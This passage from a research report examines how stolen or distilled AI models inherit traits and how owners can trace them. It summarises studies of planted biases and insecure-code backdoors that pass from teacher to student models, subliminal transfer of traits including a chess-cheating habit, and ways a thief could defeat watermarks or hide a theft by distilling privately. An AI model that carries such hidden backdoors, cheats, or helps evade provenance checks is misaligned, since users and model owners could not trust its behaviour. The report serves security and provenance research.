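where D is the score and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). If the teacher's answer scores 2 and the student's scores 1, the loss is about 0.31. If the discriminator can't tell them apart and scores both the same, the loss is about 0.69.

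The fourth step matters because a student can learn to exploit a fixed discriminator. When Chi and colleagues stopped updating theirs, within about 300 training steps the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, unlike anything the teacher wrote. When they kept updating it, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

The table shows scores on 500 held-out prompts from the same collection of chats. GPT-4o graded the answers after writing its own for reference. GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7.

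| Student | Before distillation | Fine-tuned on the text | With the discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

Every student scored higher when trained with the discriminator than when fine-tuned on the same text. The advantage held on three other sets of prompts, where fine-tuning sometimes made the student worse. On one set, fine-tuning lowered the 14-billion-parameter student's score from 49.1 to 48.2, while training with the discriminator raised it to 50.4. Human judges also preferred the students trained with the discriminator. In almost all comparisons with the original and fine-tuned versions, these students won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time.

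The largest student, a 14-billion-parameter model, finished slightly above its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, but it had started only 1.7 points below. Because the two scored so closely before any distillation, the test can't show whether the student acquired the teacher's harder skills. The answers were also at most 1,536 tokens long, which excludes long reasoning and most agent work. The experiment is good evidence that a company can copy a chat style with few queries, since it used at most about 300 million tokens of GPT-5-Chat's text, or 1% of the February estimate.

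Someone with the weights would not need a discriminator, because the teacher can score every token. The discriminator gives one score for a whole answer and has to learn from examples what makes the teacher's answers better. A discriminator built from a small student may well miss a subtle error in a proof that looks as convincing as a correct one.

In the earlier experiments with small models, methods that used the teacher's probabilities typically gained 1 to 12 points over text alone. Those gains are useful, but a company that can already buy plenty of text has stronger reasons to want the weights. The weights give it the model's real reasoning and let it retrain the model or convert it to another design, which it can't do with purchased text.

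### Open-weight models as the alternative

Open-weight models already allow retraining and conversion, so they are the more direct substitute for stolen weights. Banerjee argues that a stolen frontier model adds little if open models are only a couple of months behind. He is writing about selling weights to other countries, but the argument applies equally to distillation and further training, because a thief who waited that long could download a model of similar ability.

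The strength of this argument depends on the size of the gap. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Z.AI's GLM-5.2, which it considered probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. Its overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, in December 2025. Its cybersecurity abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier, in February 2026.

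That is two to three times the gap in Banerjee's argument, although it comes from one open model and one organization's tests. CAISI finished its assessment on July 8, and developers on both sides have released stronger models since. An average can also hide large differences between tasks, and a thief might want the skill in which open models are furthest behind.

The time it takes to use stolen weights reduces their advantage. Suppose a thief steals a model on the day of its release, when it is six months ahead of the best open models, and needs three months to train a student model with it. The student is only three months ahead when it is ready. If the thief steals the model four months before its release, the lead starts at ten months and seven remain, more than twice as many.

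Neither paid access nor open weights are available for an unreleased model. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Claude Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. Banerjee, who considers such models the most valuable to steal, gives the example of an internal OpenAI model that makes AI research five times faster. In seven months, a thief using it could do research that would take 35 months unaided. If an open-weight model already tripled the pace, the thief could have done 21 months' worth without the stolen model, which would therefore add 14. This benefit comes from running the model, but faster research would also help the thief distill it or train it further.

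For some purposes, an open-weight model is good enough, however far it trails the stolen model. Small open models rewrite web pages into training data about as well as large ones, a moderately strong teacher can suit a small student better than a very strong one, and Cursor built a competitive coding model on Kimi K2.5. The gap matters more for hard reasoning and long agent tasks, because a model can't generate correct solutions to train on for problems it never solves.

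Open models may also depend on paid access. Several of the leading ones, including GLM, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek, come from companies that the US agencies accuse of distillation. If the agencies are right that distillation is the core of these companies' work, Anthropic's new defenses should make their next models fall further behind, especially if other developers adopt similar defenses. Stolen weights would then become more valuable. If Sokhansanj's doubts are justified, the gap should change little. The models that these companies release in 2027 will provide some evidence, though the gap could also change for other reasons, such as the supply of chips.

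### The dispute over the word "theft"

US politicians and companies often describe distillation through an API as stealing a model. A bill in Congress, for instance, has the name Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Sokhansanj objects that the distiller never breaks into the developer's systems to download weights or code, and considers three kinds of intellectual property that the distiller might be taking instead:

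- **Copyright:** Distillation can't copy the developer's software, and US law doesn't treat an AI system as the author of its answers.
- **Patents:** Training on answers doesn't by itself copy a patented implementation or let the distiller use a patented method.
- **Trade secrets:** The law requires the owner to make reasonable efforts to keep the information secret, but anyone with an account can get ordinary answers.

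Sokhansanj says the best argument for a trade secret claim is that mass distillers use unusual methods, such as networks of proxy accounts, to learn more about a model than an ordinary customer could. Sokhansanj thinks such a claim is very unlikely to succeed, because any customer could get the same kind of answers, but says the case would be different if distillers obtained full hidden reasoning or token probabilities. Sokhansanj saw no evidence of that in July 2026. Anthropic's September report describes labs extracting hidden reasoning, so this objection to the claim now looks weaker, at least for the campaigns that succeeded. The record contains no evidence that distillers have obtained full token probabilities.

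Sokhansanj sees the way distillers get access as the clearer offense. Breaking a service's terms is generally not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, but using false identities to return after the developer has closed an account might be. Sokhansanj therefore wants governments to act against fraudulent access rather than create new property rights in a model's answers, because those rights would also restrict legitimate developers.

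The main objection to a trade secret claim doesn't apply to someone who breaks in and copies the weights, because closed developers keep their weights secret and don't give them to customers. The intruder also has no authorization to enter the system, whatever account they use. Sokhansanj assumes this too, using downloading the weights as the example of what distillers do not do.

Export law makes a similar distinction. Sending a copy of the weights abroad raises an export question, but Kevin Wolf, a former US official in charge of export controls, told Fortune (2026) that querying a model through an API "is not exporting the model". According to Fortune, the controls can restrict foreign access to software such as Mythos and Fable but cannot prevent distillation.

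## What the thief inherits, and how a derived model can be traced

A model built from a stolen one can inherit its errors and habits along with its abilities. It can also inherit behavior that someone planted. A saboteur might have tampered with the stolen model's training data, or the developer might have added a hidden mark to recognize copies. Inherited traits are therefore a risk to the thief, and the owner may be able to use them as evidence that the new model came from theirs.

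Most of the evidence about inheritance comes from experiments on open-weight models with up to 35 billion parameters. The evidence about tracing is thinner, consisting of one watermark experiment, tests on image models and two public disputes, neither of which involved stolen weights.

### Planted behavior

Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, tested whether a student model learns a behavior that an attacker planted in its teacher. They fine-tuned the teacher, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, on 10,000 examples, including 25 they had altered so that the summary of a product review also recommended "Gibble", an invented company. They then trained the student, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, on the teacher's answers to 5,000 other prompts.

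Given new reviews, the teacher recommended Gibble in 69.4% of its summaries and the student in 76.9%. Neither recommended it in other kinds of task. The difference between their rates is about as large as the variation between runs, but students also showed the planted habit more often than their teachers in tests with other models and other habits. One such habit was writing password generators that draw their random seed from only 1,000 values, so an attacker could try them all. It appeared in 75.8% of the teacher's programs and 88.5% of the student's.

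The habit spread further when the researchers tampered with 50 examples from many kinds of task. On tasks that neither model had trained on, the teacher recommended Gibble in 5.6% of its answers and the student in 33.4%. A thief who checked only the stolen model could badly underestimate how often a model distilled from it would show the habit.

Using a student from another model family didn't reduce the bias. A Qwen student of a Gemma teacher recommended Gibble in 74.6% of its review summaries, compared with 55.6% for the teacher. Students that started from a base model were more susceptible to the bias than those that started from a finished assistant, with rates of 50.6% and 36.6% on unfamiliar tasks.

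Training the student on the teacher's 128 highest probabilities at each position, instead of on its text alone, raised the rate at which the student showed the planted habit in review summaries by 4.2 points. In the broader attack, it raised the rate on familiar tasks from 70.4% to 72.2% but lowered it on unfamiliar ones from 36.6% to 32.8%. Training on logits seems to pass on a planted habit slightly more reliably where the teacher shows it, without spreading it further.

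A thief would have trouble noticing such a habit. The tampered models did about as well as clean ones on exam questions. A filter for unnatural text would have let the tampered answers through, and a language model that graded answers for bias couldn't distinguish them from clean ones. But someone who already knew about Gibble could search for the name.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

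Even a thorough search of the text may not be enough. In 2025, Cloud and co-authors described subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from text that has nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in these steps:

1. Instruct a teacher model to love cats.
2. Have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
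3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student about its favorite animal.

After training only on numbers, the student sometimes names cats far more often than before. Cloud and co-authors found this effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a Qwen model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Owls* that the effect did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen.

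Cloud and co-authors explain this by the shared starting point. A simplified version of their argument takes a student with weights θ₀ and a teacher with weights θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by roughly JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each weight affects each output. If the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this move and Δ is

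Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, whatever the input, so imitating the teacher on number sequences tends to move the student toward the teacher's weights in general, including the part of the change that carries the trait. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

Later experiments suggest that a shared starting model matters a great deal but isn't necessary. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a Qwen student and a Llama student trained on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher that favored cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000.

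*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports a similar gap for small models. Among students whose preference exceeded that of every control, the median gain was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model and 0.8 points when they differed in both starting weights and training data order. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

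Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found the effect when they trained small added tables of weights, a method called LoRA, but not when they trained all the weights. It also mostly vanished if the student's system prompt changed between training and testing. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports transfer after training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model, so the effect isn't confined to LoRA.

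Skills can pass the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to count letters in phrases, then trained a student model on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. A student model from a different developer did not improve. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess, and the student was trained on number sequences from that teacher. The student tried to cheat in 58.3% of its games, compared with 10.9% without the training.

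Access to probabilities made the largest difference for an entirely new skill, predicting the outputs of a small random neural network. The predictions of a student trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, while those of a student trained on the teacher's text explained none.

A shared starting point also matters less in on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores text that the student wrote. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that a preference for bears passed from teacher to student this way in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The researchers removed mentions of bears from the text, but the teacher's probabilities still favored words about them. When they left animal names out of the loss in a related experiment, transfer fell sharply, and it almost vanished when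 the teacher was smaller than the student.

### Starting from the stolen model or from scratch

A thief who trains the stolen model further, prunes it or converts it to a new design starts with any behavior planted in its weights, and ordinary training may not remove it. Chaudhari and colleagues cite work by Hubinger and co-authors in which a planted behavior persisted through later safety training on clean data.

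Even a thief who removed the behavior might bring it back by training the cleaned copy on synthetic text from an untreated copy. Because both copies started from the same stolen model, the text could pass on the behavior even if it looks harmless.

A student that starts from random weights or from another developer's model is much less likely to pick up hidden traits from text. It can still learn habits that the text shows openly, and training on the teacher's full probabilities can transmit some hidden traits too. The safest option for a thief is therefore to train a student with a different starting point on filtered text alone, but this gives up much of the advantage of having the weights.

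### Ways to recognize a descendant

The owner of a stolen model could look for four kinds of evidence in a suspect model. Most entries in the table are inferences from how each test works, and only a few are based on measurements.

| Test | What the owner needs | After fine-tuning | After conversion to a new design | After distillation into a new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret phrase | The suspect's answers to chosen prompts | Probably works | Untested | Weak or absent |
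| Forensic watermark | The suspect's weights | Works after a short run | May survive in copied parts | Lost |
| Comparing weights | The suspect's weights | Usually works | May work on copied parts | Useless |
| Comparing outputs | The suspect's outputs, and often its weights | Untested | Untested | Works on image models |

#### Secret phrases

Banerjee suggests training a model to give a distinctive response to a passphrase that only the developer knows. The developer could then enter the phrase into any suspect service. This is the only one of the four tests that works well with only a customer's access.

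Banerjee gives no figures for how well such a phrase would survive. The closest measurement comes from Dubiński and colleagues, who trained a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. The teacher did so 95.5% of the time. A student from the same base model, trained on the teacher's probabilities for number sequences, answered in French 23.5% of the time. When trained on the sequences as plain text, the student did so at most 17.0% of the time, even with 50 times as many sequences.

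Even a weak reaction could be enough for the owner to trace a derived model. If each prompt independently has a 23.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten works is 1 − 0.765¹⁰, or 93%. False alarms would be rare, since no student answered in French without the trigger.

A student with a different starting point probably wouldn't react to the phrase at all, because the thief's training text would almost never contain it. A habit like recommending Gibble, which appears in a common task, would carry over much better. But customers would see it too, and a thief who noticed it could filter it out.

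#### Forensic watermarks

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) hid a 128-bit mark in the weights. The mark identifies the time and place of origin, such as a particular server, so it could help the developer find out where a theft happened.

In simplified form, the method makes tiny increases and decreases to R randomly chosen weights, following a secret pattern. To read a bit, the owner multiplies each chosen weight by +1 or −1 according to the pattern and adds up the results. The original weights mostly cancel out, leaving noise of about σ√R, where σ is their standard deviation. The changes do not cancel out. Brown and colleagues set the size of each change to

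γ = 6σ / √R

which gives a total signal of Rγ = 6σ√R, six times the noise. With a million chosen weights, each change is only 0.6% of σ.

They also shaped the pattern so that ordinary training would disturb it less and added check bits to correct errors. After fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and the decoder recovered all 128 bits. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on one chip.

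This is a light test, since an ordinary fine-tuning run can use hundreds of times as many tokens, and Cursor's training went much further. Brown and colleagues marked only one layer and did not test deliberate removal. A thief could, for instance, scramble the mark by reordering the units in a layer, but the owner could probably undo this by matching the units with those of the original.

The mark is in a feed-forward block, so it might survive conversion to linear attention, since many such conversions keep those blocks. Distillation into a new model removes the mark completely, because the new model never receives the marked weights.

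#### Comparing outputs

A student distilled from scratch shares no weights with its teacher, so the owner has to compare what the two models do. Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, developed a test that needs the student's weights but only API access to the possible teachers. For image classifiers, it has four steps:

1. Use the student's weights to generate artificial images that it classifies with confidence.
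2. Run the student and each possible teacher on these images.
3. Score each teacher by the average of 1 / (KL(student ‖ teacher) + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.
4. Pick the teacher with the highest score.

With 100 images, this method identified the right teacher for 87% of students on CIFAR-10, with four possible teachers (25% by chance), and for 75% on the harder ImageNet, with three (33% by chance). A version that measured how similar the generated images looked was right every time for ten text-to-image models.

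These figures assume that one of the candidates is the teacher, but an owner needs to know whether their model was involved at all. Shi and colleagues tested for this on 30 pairs of text-to-image models, a third of them true teacher-student pairs. With 50 inputs, the test was right 86% of the time, compared with 67% for answering "no" to every pair.

The test also becomes unreliable when the distillation loss makes up less than half the total loss. A student trained that way may be no closer to its teacher than to an unrelated model that shares the student's architecture. Lu and Liu got better language models by mixing distillation with ordinary training, so a thief might fall below this threshold without trying to hide anything.

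Shi and colleagues did not test language models, which are probably harder to tell apart because their developers train them on much of the same web text. Similar outputs also can't show how a student got access to its teacher, because distilling the model through an API could produce the same resemblance as distilling it from stolen weights.

### The Pangu dispute

Comparing weights should give the clearest evidence of copying, because independent training runs don't produce the same numbers. But a 2025 dispute shows that a comparison can still be inconclusive.

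On June 30 of that year, Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters. Four days later, an anonymous author posted an analysis under the name HonestAGI, alleging that Huawei's model was derived from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-14B. As zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the news site TMTPost, the analysis found a correlation of 0.927 between the distributions of the two models' attention weights. It also cited a notice in Huawei's code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

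Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The lab acknowledged that it had referred to other open-source code (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*).

HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder found an archived copy. ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025) summarizes a Chinese news report in which a former Huawei employee also claimed that Pangu reused elements of Qwen.

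The copyright notice is good evidence that Huawei used some of Alibaba's code, which fits Huawei's account. It is weak evidence about the weights, because a developer can train new weights with borrowed code. The correlation is calculated from the weights, but it compares their overall distributions rather than the individual numbers. Two developers with similar designs and training settings might get similar distributions independently. Interpreting the 0.927 would require the same calculation for many pairs of unrelated models and many pairs of models known to be related.

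The evidence reported in the press justifies suspicion but doesn't prove that Huawei reused Qwen's weights. Matching individual units between the two models would be stronger evidence, as would checkpoints from early in Pangu's training, if Huawei released them. Alibaba had published Qwen for anyone to download, so proof of reuse would have raised questions of credit and licensing rather than theft of secret weights.

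### How Composer 2's base came to light

Cursor kept the weights of Composer 2 private, so outsiders could not compare them with those of other models. But users spotted references to Kimi and pressed Cursor for an explanation, and the company confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

A name left in a product is a useful lead but weak proof. It could be out of date or refer to another component, and it doesn't show how much of the original model remains. In this case, Cursor and Moonshot supplied the proof themselves, but they were legitimate partners with little reason to deny the connection. A thief would have good reason to rename the model and deny its origin, and Cursor's case doesn't show that testing the model's answers would have identified its base model.

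### Why private use is harder to detect

Every test needs some access to the suspect model. If a thief publishes the weights, the owner can run all four tests. If the thief only sells access, the owner can try secret phrases and study the answers but can't read a watermark or compare weights. If the thief uses the model only on their own machines, the owner can't run any of the tests.

Banerjee thinks a developer could easily recognize a stolen model that a state published or served to customers. He also expects states to avoid publishing one, because public knowledge of the theft would hurt them diplomatically.

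Distillation and synthetic data make it easy for a thief to keep the stolen model private. The thief can use it to train a student model, then delete the stolen copy and release only the student. The student contains no watermark and no copied weights, and any resemblance between its answers and the original model's could have come from training on answers obtained through paid access. To prove theft, the owner would probably need evidence from outside the model, such as records of the break-in or testimony from someone who took part.
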